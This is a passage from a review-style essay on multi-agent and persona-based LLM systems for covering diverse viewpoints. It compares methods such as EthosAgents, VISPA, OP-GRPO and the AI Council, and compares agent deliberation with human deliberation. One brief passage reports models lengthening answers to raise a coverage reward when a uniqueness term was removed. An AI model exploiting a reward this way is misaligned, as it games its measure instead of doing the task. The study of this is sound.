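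Outside health, EthosAgents has a smaller advantage over Modular Pluralism than Zhong and colleagues' results suggest. They reran both systems on the general situations from the 2024 tests, with Llama 2 13B as the main model. EthosAgents covered 30.0% and Modular Pluralism 22.2%, but the original Modular Pluralism paper reported 29.4% with that model. The two Modular Pluralism results differ by 7.2 points, nearly as much as the 7.8-point improvement reported for EthosAgents.

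### Comments without persona descriptions

VISPA avoids persona descriptions altogether. It starts from a pool of 31 values, including tradition, fairness, honour and the southern African ethic of Ubuntu, and uses an entailment model to select the six most relevant to the question. For each selected value, it generates one comment while adjusting the model's hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the text at a given layer:

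new h = h + λ × v.

The vector v is the direction in which the hidden state shifts when a text expresses the value, and λ sets how far VISPA moves the hidden state in that direction. VISPA learns v from pairs of texts that differ only in their stance towards the value. Steering towards several conflicting values at once makes the output unstable, so VISPA generates the comments separately and merges them.

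The Llama 3 8B results give the cleanest comparison in the table of VITAL scores, because by default the same model also writes VISPA's comments. Coverage was 18.9% with the question only, 27.4% with the request for diverse views, and 30.7% with VISPA. The request alone accounts for 72% of VISPA's improvement over the plain answer. The remaining 3.3 points are some evidence that separate comments increase coverage further, though the figures come from different papers and the answers may differ in length.

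Choosing relevant values improved coverage less than the design suggests. *VISPA* comp


ares its selected values with six values picked at random and with a fixed list of ten basic values. Averaged over six main models, coverage was 34.7% with the random values, 36.3% with the fixed list and 36.7% with the selected values. One of the paper's examples, about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, suggests why. The reference list contains the protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. The six selected values were benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. Several of these lead to similar arguments about saving lives, and none is directly about property or the environment.

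Coverage fell when the researchers replaced VISPA's learned directions with random vectors, so the method's gains depend on those directions, not just on disturbing the model six times.

### Training one model to cover many views

A developer could also train one model to write answers that cover more views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes one such method, OP-GRPO, which needs no community models, personas or mediator when a user asks a question.

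The training data consists of about 30,800 situations, each with at least five different perspectives. Most of the perspectives come from the same machine-written and human-checked collection of values behind the 2024 coverage tests. The model first learns from examples to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. It then practises on new situations, and each attempt earns a reward with three parts:

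R = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2).

Coverage depends on the share of reference perspectives that appear in the model's list. A similarity model pairs each generated perspective with at most one reference perspective, so one vague sentence cannot count as several matches. Uniqueness depends on the share of the list that isn't repeated. If there are eight reference perspectives and the model lists six distinct ones, five of which match, the list scores 1.2 for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and up to 0.2 for format, for a maximum total of 1.7. Adding a seventh perspective that nearly repeats an earlier one would lower that maximum to 1.4.

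For each situation, the model writes a group of answers. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer's reward with the others':

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer during training because the model could raise its coverage by listing more perspectives. With the reward, their length levelled off.

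On situations from the same collection, the trained version of Qwen3 8B scored 47.2, while Modular Pluralism and a prompted GPT-5.4 both scored 39.2. That test favours the trained model, which was trained on thousands of lists in the same style. The researchers therefore also used a benchmark they call OP-Bench, made up of the 60 questions from the OvertonScore survey, where members of the public supplied the viewpoints.

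| Method | Models | Score on OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | GPT-5.4 | 0.441 |
| Trained | Qwen3 8B | 0.428 |
| Trained | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.424 |
| Prompted | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.421 |
| Prompted | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.394 |
| Modular Pluralism | Six Mistral 7B models and Qwen3 14B | 0.389 |
| Prompted | Qwen3 8B | 0.337 |

Training improved Qwen3 8B from 0.337 to 0.428. The gain for Llama 3.2 3B was a third as large. A prompted model with 3 billion parameters matched a system of seven larger models.

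The table does not show that one model is generally better than several, because the base models differ in capability. Modular Pluralism ran on six copies of Mistral 7B, an older model, and used Qwen3 14B to merge their comments. Fu and colleagues did not report how Qwen3 14B scores alone, so the effect of the community models is unknown. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but it is by far the most capable model in the comparison. Nobody gave GPT-5.4 a set of personas and merged the results, which would have been a more informative test.

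The prompted baseline was also weaker than it could have been. Its prompt specified "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints", which are angles of analysis. An essay could cover all of them while supporting only one side. For example, it could discuss the history, technology and economics of a car-free centre without mentioning a driver who needs to reach a clinic. By contrast, the merging instruction for Modular Pluralism called for diverse values and a different perspective in every sentence.

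Finally, Fu and colleagues changed what the score measures. The original survey asked people how well the whole answer represented their view. Fu and colleagues instead used an automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether the answer contained at least one clear perspective that matched a participant's view. This is reasonable for answers that set out many positions, but it favours answers written as lists of perspectives. The scores are not comparable with the original range of 0.35 to 0.41, and the small gap between GPT-5.4 and the trained model could easily reflect the judge's errors.

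### What a fair baseline needs

A comparison between several personas and a single model should start with the same base model on both sides. If a stronger model writes the personas or merges their comments, it should also write the single-model answer, or at least provide the same help with it. Otherwise, any difference in the viewpoints covered may only reflect the stronger model's greater knowledge.

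The single model also needs an explicit request for several views. On VITAL, adding this request raised average coverage from 26.9% to 31.4%, more than the change from the plain model to EthosAgents. A good request asks who the decision affects, what each group would want and why, and where their reasons conflict. A designer who writes six careful persona descriptions should put similar effort into the single-model prompt they are compared with.

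A fair test lets the multi-agent system and the single model generate the same amount of text, measured in tokens and including drafts the user never sees. EthosAgents writes about 1,080 words of comments before it begins the answer. A single model could use the same allowance to write notes, look for missing groups and then answer. When the agents and the main model differ in size, compute is a better measure than tokens. *Modular Pluralism* estimates that six 7-billion-parameter agents add about 10% to the compute used by a 405-billion-parameter main model. With a 7-billion-parameter main model, the same agents add roughly 600%.

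The final answers should also be equally long, since either approach can produce longer answers. Modular Pluralism's answers were shorter on VITAL, but in the tests by Fu and colleagues they averaged 784 tokens, while the summaries from three of the trained models averaged 314 to 349, excluding the list of perspectives that a trained model writes before its summary. Researchers can set a common word limit or compare coverage at several lengths.

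These conditions make the overall comparison fair, but finding out which component caused an improvement also requires testing a few reduced versions of the system, all with the same base model, budget and answer length.

| Version to compare with the full system | What a lead for the full system would mean |
|---|---|
| One prompt that asks for the views of everyone affected, with room for notes | The system adds something beyond a good request and extra writing |
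| One prompt that contains all six persona descriptions | Separate agents add something beyond the ideas in the descriptions |
| Six separate comments without personas, merged in the same way | Personas add something beyond repeated attempts |
| The six persona comments, printed without merging | The mediator adds something beyond its source material |

The second version would be especially informative for EthosAgents. DeepSeek-R1's six descriptions already list the relevant values, duties and stakeholders, so a single model that read them might cover most of the checklist in one attempt. The last version will usually cover more than the merged answer because it is longer. Researchers would therefore have to shorten both to the same length or ask readers which they find more useful.

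None of the comparisons above adds a round of discussion to the same agents, so they cannot show whether the Public Health Steward would have noticed a missing group after reading the other five comments, or would have started to agree with them.

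## Do agents keep their differences when they talk?

Agents that start on opposite sides of a contested question usually move closer together as they read one another's messages, and they drop many of the facts behind their positions. The evidence suggests that agents are better at keeping a position their base model would have chosen anyway, which is little help to a designer who uses personas to add views the model would not volunteer.

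### Why agents move towards one another

Agents built on the same base model share its priors, whatever their personas. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld and colleagues found that agents told to argue from a US political party's perspective drifted towards the model's own views. When the researchers trained the model further to change those views, the agents drifted towards the new ones. In an echo-chamber study published in *PLOS One*, even agents that began in agreement shifted, often towards liberal positions.

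The number of agents on each side also matters. In a group of five where every agent reads all the others' messages, a lone dissenter reads four messages against its position, while each member of the majority reads three in favour and one against.

Small models respond poorly to such pressure. *Preserving Disagreement* describes three abandoned designs for a policy simulation that used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first, each agent read summaries of all the others' criticisms before reconsidering its ranking of three policies. The agents switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, typically one that none of them had supported at first. In the second, each agent read only criticism from perspectives expected to conflict with its own, but even a single relevant objection could make it change its position. In the third, agents reread their own reasoning and checked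 it against their assigned values, and none changed its vote in ten runs. The models either kept a position entirely or gave it up entirely, with no sign that they could consider an objection and reject it.

Speaking order is another cause of conformity, because later speakers see earlier messages before committing to an answer. *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025) compared two formats in which models assigned blame in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict when the models answered simultaneously, but it tended to conform when they took turns, and the order of speakers strongly affected its verdicts.

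### Some personas carry more weight

An agent's influence can also depend on the persona attached to its message. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) prepared the agents' opening arguments in advance to change an agent's persona without changing what it said. In one task, an agent took a position on a claim, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras, and another agent tried to change its mind. The researchers removed claims explicitly about race or gender.

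When GPT-4o had no persona, it changed its position 66% of the time if its opponent was labeled "White" and between 76% and 79% of the time if its opponent was labeled "Black", "Hispanic" or "Asian". Across three models and two tasks, the gap between the most and least trusted labels averaged 6.7 percentage points. Labels also affected how firmly an agent held its own position, with an average gap of 4.7 points.

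Agents changed sides more often when the agent persuading them had the same label. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent being persuaded changed sides in 34% of all racial pairings, but in 46% of those where both agents had the same label. With DeepSeek-V3, Black persuaders changed White agents' minds more often than White persuaders changed Black agents' minds. Longer discussions did not close this gap, which was 20 points after one round and 24 after five. With Gemini, a similar gap grew from 10 points to 27 as the number of persuaders increased.

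The models tested are older, and newer ones may favour different labels or none. But the experiment shows why a panel with one seat per group may not give each group equal influence. If the same favouritism applies to other labels, a persona that is the only one of its kind also has no ally that is easy to persuade. Value profiles that leave out demographic details would at least remove this cue.

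### Following facts through a discussion

Agents can lose individual facts as well as positions when they talk. *The Deliberative Illusion* introduces DelibTrace, a method for tracking both, and applies it to 710 ethical dilemmas and 1,044 news stories. The dilemmas came from Reddit users who asked whether they had behaved badly and received divided verdicts. For each news story, GPT-5 wrote a yes-or-no question that people were likely to disagree on.

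GPT-5 also split each background text into short, checkable facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. On average, an ethical case had about 12 facts and a news story had about 16, with 8 critical facts in each. GPT-5 then sorted the facts into four overlapping sets, none of which contained them all. This imitates a real discussion, where people know different things.

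Each agent received a set of facts and a starting answer, yes or no, and wrote a post that was supposed to mention every fact. In each of three further rounds, it read other agents' posts and rewrote its own as a single paragraph. The researchers told it to keep its facts as far as possible. They tried three arrangements: all agents reading one another's posts, a branching tree, and a chain in which each agent read only its neighbours' posts.

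After every round, GPT-5 identified the facts in each post. If B is the set of facts that an agent started with and B′ is the set in its latest post, the agent's fact survival is

J(B, B′) = |B ∩ B′| / |B ∪ B′|,

the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. The agent-level score averages this over all agents. The system-level score pools the agents' facts before applying the formula, so a fact survives if at least one agent still mentions it.

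Stance entropy applies the entropy measure from *Prompts to Proxies* to the shares p(s) of agents that answer yes and no. The formula is H = −Σ p(s) × log p(s), without rescaling the maximum to 1.

One case concerned a woman whose boyfriend had not renewed his passport before a trip they had paid for together. She had reminded him several times and now planned to say nothing and travel alone if necessary. One agent began with six facts and the view that she was wrong. After three rounds, its post contained two of those facts and one new one, so its survival score was 2/7, or 29%. It now concluded that her choice "isn't wrong", although it still preferred one last warning.

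The agent-level score can also drop below 1 when an agent loses nothing. If the agent in the example had kept all six facts and learned a seventh, it would have scored 6/7. The system-level score avoids this problem because the pooled starting set already contains every fact on the list.

### What disappears

The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds. The ranges cover the three reading arrangements.

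| Base model | Ethical dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35–47% | 27–32% |
| Gemini 3 | 77–78% | 62–65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 77–78% | 70–72% |

The worst loss occurred when GPT-4.1 agents discussed the news in a chain, and nearly 73% of the critical facts disappeared. The newer Gemini and Qwen models lost between 22% and 38%. GPT-4.1's shorter style may explain part of the difference. When asked to describe news articles briefly, it wrote 87 words on average, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

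Rewriting alone explains only some of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts on news stories without reading anyone else's, the survival rate of critical facts fell by 19 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 68 points when they all read each other's posts. But agents in a discussion had more material to fit into one paragraph, so the difference reflects compression as well as social influence.

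The design also makes lost details hard to recover. After the opening post, an agent sees its own latest text and the posts it reads, but not its original list of facts. Once a detail has disappeared from every post, no agent can bring it back unless the model already knows it. The researchers suggest a shared record of the evidence as one remedy, but have not tested it.

Specific facts were more likely to disappear than general ones. On a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (highly abstract), the surviving facts averaged 2.73 and the lost ones 2.33. In a discussion of the car-free centre, a general concern about access would be more likely to survive than the fact that disabled drivers' permits take six weeks to arrive. After three rounds, GPT-5 judged the surviving facts, taken together, to be seriously misleading in 65% of the ethical cases and 58% of the news stories, up from 31% and 34%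 after the first round.

A group that has lost details may also be less able to check a false claim. In one test, researchers gave a single GPT-4.1 agent misinformation about a news story and a position opposed to everyone else's. The false claim appeared in 59% of the final outputs, even though the other agents had true facts from the article. When GPT-4.1 had the complete article, it recognised every one of these claims as misinformation.

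The measured size of these losses depends partly on GPT-5, which chose the critical facts and looked for them in the posts. Human annotators agreed with its choice of critical facts 77% of the time. Some of those choices are therefore disputable, but the losses were also large when the researchers counted all facts.

### Whose position wins?

Stance entropy fell steadily in the GPT-4.1 discussions under all three reading arrangements. To find out which way the agents were moving, the researchers gave each base model the full background and asked it the question directly. Its answer matched the corresponding group's majority view in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, topic and arrangement.

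This fits the idea that agents return to the base model's preferences, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the model and the group each answered yes 70% of the time for unrelated reasons, they would still match in 58% of cases. Some matches may also occur because both reached a sensible conclusion from the same evidence. Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence of the model's influence because they changed the model's views and found that the agents' views shifted accordingly.

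GPT-4.1 agents told to keep their original view unless they met overwhelming evidence stayed much more divided than agents with the usual instructions, but they did not keep many more facts. An agent speaking for the wheelchair user might still oppose a closure without permits but stop mentioning that the bus stop is too far from the clinic, so a mediator would learn her position but not the reason for it.

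*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* found that newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, changed their answers much less. The agents, which had no personas, each answered 50 questions from international opinion surveys, then debated in groups of two or three. An agent's final option matched its first 92% to 97% of the time.

The language of the debates changed far more than the answers. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71% to 96% of replies when told to look for common ground, and in 10% to 19% when told to test every position. They reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies across all the debates.

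These results do not necessarily conflict with the drift in DelibTrace. Agents without personas start with answers their models tend to give, so the base model's bias favours keeping those answers. DelibTrace assigned the starting answers, and the bias often favoured changing them. The models and instructions also differed. A direct test would give the newer models opposing personas on the same survey questions.

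Stable answers are also weak evidence of how many viewpoints a group contains. In a debate about whether university matters more for boys than for girls, GPT-5.6 and another model, Inkling, both began with "completely disagree", so the group had only one position from the start. They argued about the reasons, and Inkling revised some of its own. An agent can also keep its choice while agreeing less with its own argument. After a challenge from another agent, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier statement fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while the probability of its chosen option barely changed.

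### The martingale result

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why debate added so little in their tests, where most questions had a correct answer. They represent an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The larger an answer's weight, the more likely the agent is to give it. After each round, the agent takes its own answer and those it has read, and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

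Let A be an agent's total weight, p the share of that weight on the correct answer, and n the number of agents. If the agents are identical and all read one another, about np of them will give the correct answer on average. The expected share after the update is therefore

(pA + np) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. One debate may move towards the correct answer and another away from it, but the movements cancel out across many debates. A majority vote can still improve the group's result.

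The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, but can fail when each agent reads only its neighbors in a line or a ring. The model also includes only the count of each answer, not the arguments for it, so a well-argued objection has the same effect as a bare "no". Real debates followed the prediction only roughly. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of agents running Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 80% on medical questions, but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic.

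The algebra applies whether or not the tracked answer is correct. If five identical agents each had a 60% chance of supporting the car-free centre, average support over many debates should remain 60%. Minority views could still disappear within each debate, because average support would also be 60% if 60% of the debates ended in unanimous support and 40% in unanimous opposition.

The model itself predicts a milder narrowing. If each of the five agents starts with a total weight of 5, the chance that two of them give different answers falls from 48% before the first update to an average of about 46% after it. Later updates reduce it by less, because each new answer is a smaller part of the total weight.

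Personas complicate the analysis because they make the agents different. Choi and colleagues show that the combined belief of unlike agents can still be a martingale, meaning it has no systematic drift in one direction, if all the agents have the same total weight and read one another. But the agents in Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates did drift towards their model's views, so something besides counting answers must have moved them. The theorem therefore explains why debate may fail to improve accuracy, but does not show whether debate preserves disagreement on contested questions.

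It also led to remedies that favour the majority answer. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In another, every agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. Each rule raised average accuracy from 73% to 76% after two rounds, but in debates on questions like the car-free centre, these rules would speed up the loss of minority positions.

### A different base model for each perspective

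If agents converge because they share a base model, using several models should help. *Preserving Disagreement* tested this with a system called the AI Council. Three agents each argue for a different policy option over three rounds, first making a case for it, then criticising the other two, and finally defending their own. Seven evaluators, each assigned a value perspective, then read the whole debate and rank the options without seeing one another's rankings.

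The study included 120 of these deliberations, 60 on child welfare and 60 on urban housing. On each topic, all the agents used Mistral 7B in 25 runs. In the other 35, each evaluator used a different model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the debaters also used different models.

The main measure was first-choice concentration. If m of the N evaluators choose the most popular of K options,

concentration = (m − N/K) / (N − N/K).

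A plain top share among three options cannot fall below a third, so this measure subtracts the number of votes that an even split would give. Seven evaluators cannot divide evenly among three options, so the lowest possible score is 14.3%, for a 3–2–2 split. A unanimous vote scores 100%. (The formula printed in the paper rounds N/K down, but its listed values fit the unrounded version given here.)

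| Topic | Concentration, one model | Concentration, mixed models | Average votes for the top option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | Fell from 5.6 to 4.5 out of 7 |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | Fell from 4.5 to 3.4 out of 7 |

Mixing models affected which option won on housing. Public housing won 23 of the 25 single-model runs. In the 35 mixed runs, rent control won 15, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, with 5 ties. On child welfare, mixing models added dissenting votes but seldom changed the winner. Intensive support for families won all 25 single-model runs and 32 of the 35 mixed ones. That option was an obvious favourite because it offered more resources per family.

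Not all of the added disagreement came from the assigned values. Three of the seven evaluators shared a security-focused perspective and differed only in role and model. On child welfare, one consistently favoured established methods, while another often drifted into arguments about performance. A mixed panel can therefore look more varied even when some members represent their perspectives poorly.

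The comparison also has only one single-model baseline, Mistral 7B, and another model might have produced less agreement. Changing the debaters' models changed the text the evaluators read, so the results do not isolate the effect of the evaluators' own models. Because the evaluators never had to defend their rankings to one another, the result is stronger evidence for using mixed models to make separate judgements after a debate than for using them in the debate itself.

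Evidence from agents that do talk is less encouraging. In DelibTrace, a mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents retained 60% of critical facts about news stories after three rounds, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT versions. But groups built from just one of those three models retained between 53% and 56% on average, depending on which agents read which others. Most of the advantage may therefore come from including models that lose fewer facts, rather than from mixing models. Mixing model families also hardly changed which options agents supported in the survey debates.

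### Giving more weight to faithful agents

The AI Council was also designed to give less weight to evaluators that strayed from their assigned values. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each evaluator's reasoning from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted the assigned perspective, without seeing that evaluator's ranking or the other evaluators' texts. The system gave two points to an evaluator's first choice and one to its second, then multiplied the points by this coherence score.

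Weighting agents by coherence can widen or narrow the range of views in the result, depending on which positions the most coherent agents favour. On child welfare, weighting reduced concentration from 46.1% to 40.8%. The evaluators for pragmatism and simplicity usually supported the popular option, but their average coherence was only about 0.6, so weighting reduced their influence and gave dissenting views more. On housing, concentration rose slightly, from 22.9% to 26.6%, because the evaluators with the highest coherence, for performance (0.95) and risk tolerance (0.86), usually both favoured deregulation.

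The scores are reasonably consistent. When GPT-5.2 rated a sample of the same texts, its scores correlated with Claude's at 0.74 on child welfare and 0.88 on housing. But consistent scores are not necessarily fair weights. Most perspectives had only one evaluator and one model, so a low score may mean that the model was weak or badly matched to the perspective. People who care most about simplicity should not lose influence because a small model argued their case poorly. A low score is a better reason to replace the model or rewrite the persona than to discount the view. *Preserving Disagreement* recommends reporting both weighted and unweighted results.

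The size of the models also limits what the experiment can show. The study listed pairs of perspectives that should conflict, such as security and risk tolerance, and checked whether both sides argued coherently from their values. Both sides did in 55% of cases on child welfare and 45% on housing. Larger models may represent values more faithfully and respond less abruptly to objections, but the study did not test this. It also did not compare the Council with one strong model asked to simulate all seven evaluators.

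### Choosing which messages agents read

A designer can also control which messages each agent receives. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter model to select the messages that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The filter returns only the message numbers and the software passes on the original texts, so a selected minority argument reaches the next round verbatim rather than summarized.

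They justify the filter with a formula for redundancy. Suppose n agents give equally reliable estimates of a true answer, and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ. The number of independent agents that would be equally informative is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, twenty agents are equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise this number above 2.

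The filter improved accuracy on six benchmarks, most of which test reasoning and knowledge. With four agents on Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary debate averaged 54%, a majority vote without debate 61%, and debate with the filter 64%. The full method also shows agents an uncertainty score for each message and the previous majority answer, so the filter does not account for all of the gain. On arithmetic, accuracy was 80% when selecting disagreeing messages and 73% when selecting similar ones.

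The formula does not apply directly to contested questions because they have no true answer for the agents to estimate. The filter could still reduce the pressure to join the majority. If twelve agents support the car-free centre, six oppose it and two want exemptions, it could pass on one message from each camp instead of twelve versions of the same argument. A designer using it this way should probably leave out the majority answer, since it would show dissenters that they are outnumbered.

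Balanced messages do not guarantee that an agent will keep its position. The small models in the AI Council's early trials could abandon a view after one relevant objection. Nguyen and colleagues tested models of similar size or smaller and measured whether the agents reached correct answers, not whether minority views persisted.

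## Does agent deliberation work like human deliberation?

People also change their minds when they deliberate, and political scientists count some of that change as success. A change in agents' positions is therefore not a fault in itself, but it would be more reassuring if agents changed their positions the way people do.

So far, agent deliberation mostly does not work like human deliberation. Agents discuss a topic about as politely and thoroughly as people do, but they start with more similar answers, and discussion does less to align their choices with their reasons. These differences are a serious problem for predicting what a public would decide, but they matter less to a designer who only wants an answer that includes more views.

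### Meta-consensus

Theorists once treated consensus as the natural goal of deliberation. Critics objected that people with different values may never agree, and the political scientists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek proposed a different aim, meta-consensus. People reach it when they share an understanding of how reasons bear on the options, even if they still disagree about what to do. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) lists three forms: agreement on which values are legitimate, which beliefs are credible, and which options deserve consideration.

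For example, the resident with asthma and the shop owner might agree on how a car-free centre would affect air quality and deliveries but still vote differently. Each would understand why the other voted that way.

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) measures this with the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after a discussion, participants privately rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue ("considerations") and rank a short list of policy options ("preferences"). For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. A correlation of 1 again means an identical order, and −1 means a reversed order.

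Flechtner gives the formula as

DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ |ρ(C) − ρ(P)|,

where n is the number of pairs, ρ(C) is a pair's correlation on considerations, and ρ(P) is its correlation on preferences.

Suppose the resident and the shop owner have a correlation of 0.8 on considerations but 0.2 on preferences. Their score is 1 − 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.2. They see the issue very similarly but have quite different preferences, so the listed considerations do not explain their disagreement. If both correlations were −0.5, the pair would get the maximum score of 1 despite disagreeing about most things.

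Flechtner states that the index runs from −1 to 1, but the formula allows lower scores. Two correlations can differ by as much as 2, so a single pair can score −3. A group of five would score −1.4 if all five rated the considerations identically but three ranked the options in one order and two in reverse. Real groups seldom score this low, and Niemeyer and colleagues put the usual range between 0 and 1.

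Comparing scores from different studies requires care for two other reasons. Studies may use different formulas, since *deliberr*, a software package for calculating the index, offers both an original and an adjusted one (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026). Niemeyer and colleagues warn that scores are strictly comparable only when groups answer the same survey.

A citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, is an example of a large improvement. Its 12 members had to recommend whether to pave, maintain or close a track through the Daintree rainforest. At first they agreed on many considerations, but their preferences didn't reflect this, and the group scored −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. After deliberation, the jurors' preferences matched their shared considerations much better, and the score rose to 0.49.

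Few forums change this much, but the index rose in 16 of the 19 that Niemeyer and colleagues studied. They estimate the average effect of taking part at 0.113. In a Swedish study, two groups that deliberated improved, while a control group that only answered the survey twice did not.

### Good manners and small gains

Flechtner compared these human results with groups of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy, bioethics and the future of a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Of the 11 model configurations, nine used a single model for all five agents, such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, and two mixed models from different families.

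The agents in each configuration discussed each topic under two sets of instructions. One only told them to deliberate, and the other also told them to engage with other perspectives and avoid "premature consensus". In a third condition, the agents answered the survey twice without talking. Each combination was repeated five times, for a total of 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs. *Can LLMs deliberate?* presents the software, DelibSim, as an open benchmark for other researchers.

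| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Average distance between participants, before | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Average distance between participants, after | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The agents' index gain and distances come from the runs with the longer instructions. The distance measure treats each participant's survey answers as a point in space, so a larger distance means the group's answers differ more.

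The discourse scores come from AQuA, an automated measure related to the Discourse Quality Index. Researchers use the index to code speeches for qualities such as justification, respect and engagement with opposing views. The human benchmark is Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a survey, learns about an issue, discusses it and answers again. The agents' average score was almost the same as the Europolis average, but the agents' scores varied much less.

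Agents can score well on discourse quality without interacting, however. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared debates between six agents with monologue versions, in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns. Two AI judges rated the monologues at least as highly as the debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good. Debates in which no agent changed sides also scored at least as high as those in which an agent did, on every measure except concern for the common good.

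It is harder to score well on the index just by being polite. With the longer instructions, the agents gained about 0.029 more than agents that only repeated the survey, roughly 30% of the human gain. The 95% intervals are −0.004 to 0.076 for agents and 0.026 to 0.196 for people, so the true gap between agents and people could be much smaller or larger than estimated.

The agents' gain also depended on the topic. It was largest, at about 0.24, for the Fremantle bridge, and negative for Swiss healthcare reform and for begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that agents do better on concrete local questions than on ethically contested ones, which, if true, would be a problem for systems designed for contested questions. However, the effects on individual topics are not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

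A group's starting score also limits how much it can gain. Five agents with identical answers would score 1 before deliberating and could not improve. Flechtner suggests that models start with much of the shared understanding that people have to build, which would leave them less to gain from deliberation. A small rise in the index is therefore ambiguous without the starting score.

The distances between answers are easier to interpret. The agents' answers began about a third as diverse as people's. They then moved 4% further apart, while people's moved 6% closer together. Flechtner sees this difference as evidence that agents do not integrate different views as people do. But agents that begin close together have little room to converge, so I would not expect them to converge as people did even if they handled disagreement well. Their similar starting answers also explain why these groups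 did not lose opposing positions, which does happen when researchers assign agents to different sides.

### Was it a fair trial?

The low starting diversity is partly due to the setup. Flechtner set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. At that setting a model always picks the most probable token, so five copies with the same instructions should answer the first survey almost identically. The groups that mixed model families are a better test of what models can bring to a discussion, and they began at about 9.5, still half the human figure.

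The agents also exchanged only two rounds of comments and received no new evidence, whereas people in an assembly may spend days hearing from experts and questioning them. Some of the human gain probably comes from this learning, since Niemeyer and colleagues found that information alone can raise the index.

More rounds might not help, though. In the analysis by Niemeyer and colleagues, longer human forums did not gain more than shorter ones. Group building had the largest effect of any design feature, especially when participants wrote their own rules for the discussion. Flechtner's agents received their rules in a prompt, which is closer to the weaker practice of briefing a group. A future test could let agents write the rules themselves. But group building may help people by creating trust, and it is unclear what would take the place of trust among copies of a model.

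### Agents with personas from real assemblies

Flechtner also tested whether personas could supply the missing diversity, using the value profiles described earlier in 60 deliberations across three topics and two models. Flechtner told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in both the survey and the discussion.

The personas raised the starting distance well above the human level, to 27.7, but the index did not improve.

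| Change after deliberation | Agents with personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Reason Index | −0.058 | +0.099 |
| Agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Agreement on preferences | −0.008 | +0.104 |

The human figure for the index covers all 12 assemblies, and the other two cover only the topics in the persona test.

People came to agree more about both the considerations and the options, but agreement about the options grew more. Agents came to agree more about the considerations but kept their preferences almost unchanged. Flechtner calls this an inversion of the human pattern and infers that agents tend to adjust their reasons to fit their preferences.

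In the table, agreement on considerations rose nearly as much among agents as among people, but the agents' preferences did not move as people's did. The agents therefore reproduced part of the human pattern rather than inverting it. The averages don't show why the agents' considerations changed. An agent might have adjusted its reasons to protect its choice, or it might have accepted a point from another agent that was too weak to change its ranking.

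The test is also too small to rule out an improvement. An estimate of −0.058 with a p-value of 0.456 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.21 to 0.09, and the upper end is almost as large as the human gain. Runs on the same topic resemble one another, which reduces the effective sample size. If the 60 runs were split evenly between topics and as similar within topics as those in the main study (a correlation of about 0.11), they would provide about as much information as 19 independent runs. The rise in agreement on considerations has a p-value of 0.039, which would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four outcomes.

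Two features of the design may have kept preferences fixed. The instruction to hold a viewpoint consistently discourages agents from changing their minds, and the second survey showed them their earlier answers. Jang and colleagues found that restating an agent's starting position in a single line sharply reduced how often it changed sides. But the considerations still changed, so these features are at most a partial explanation.

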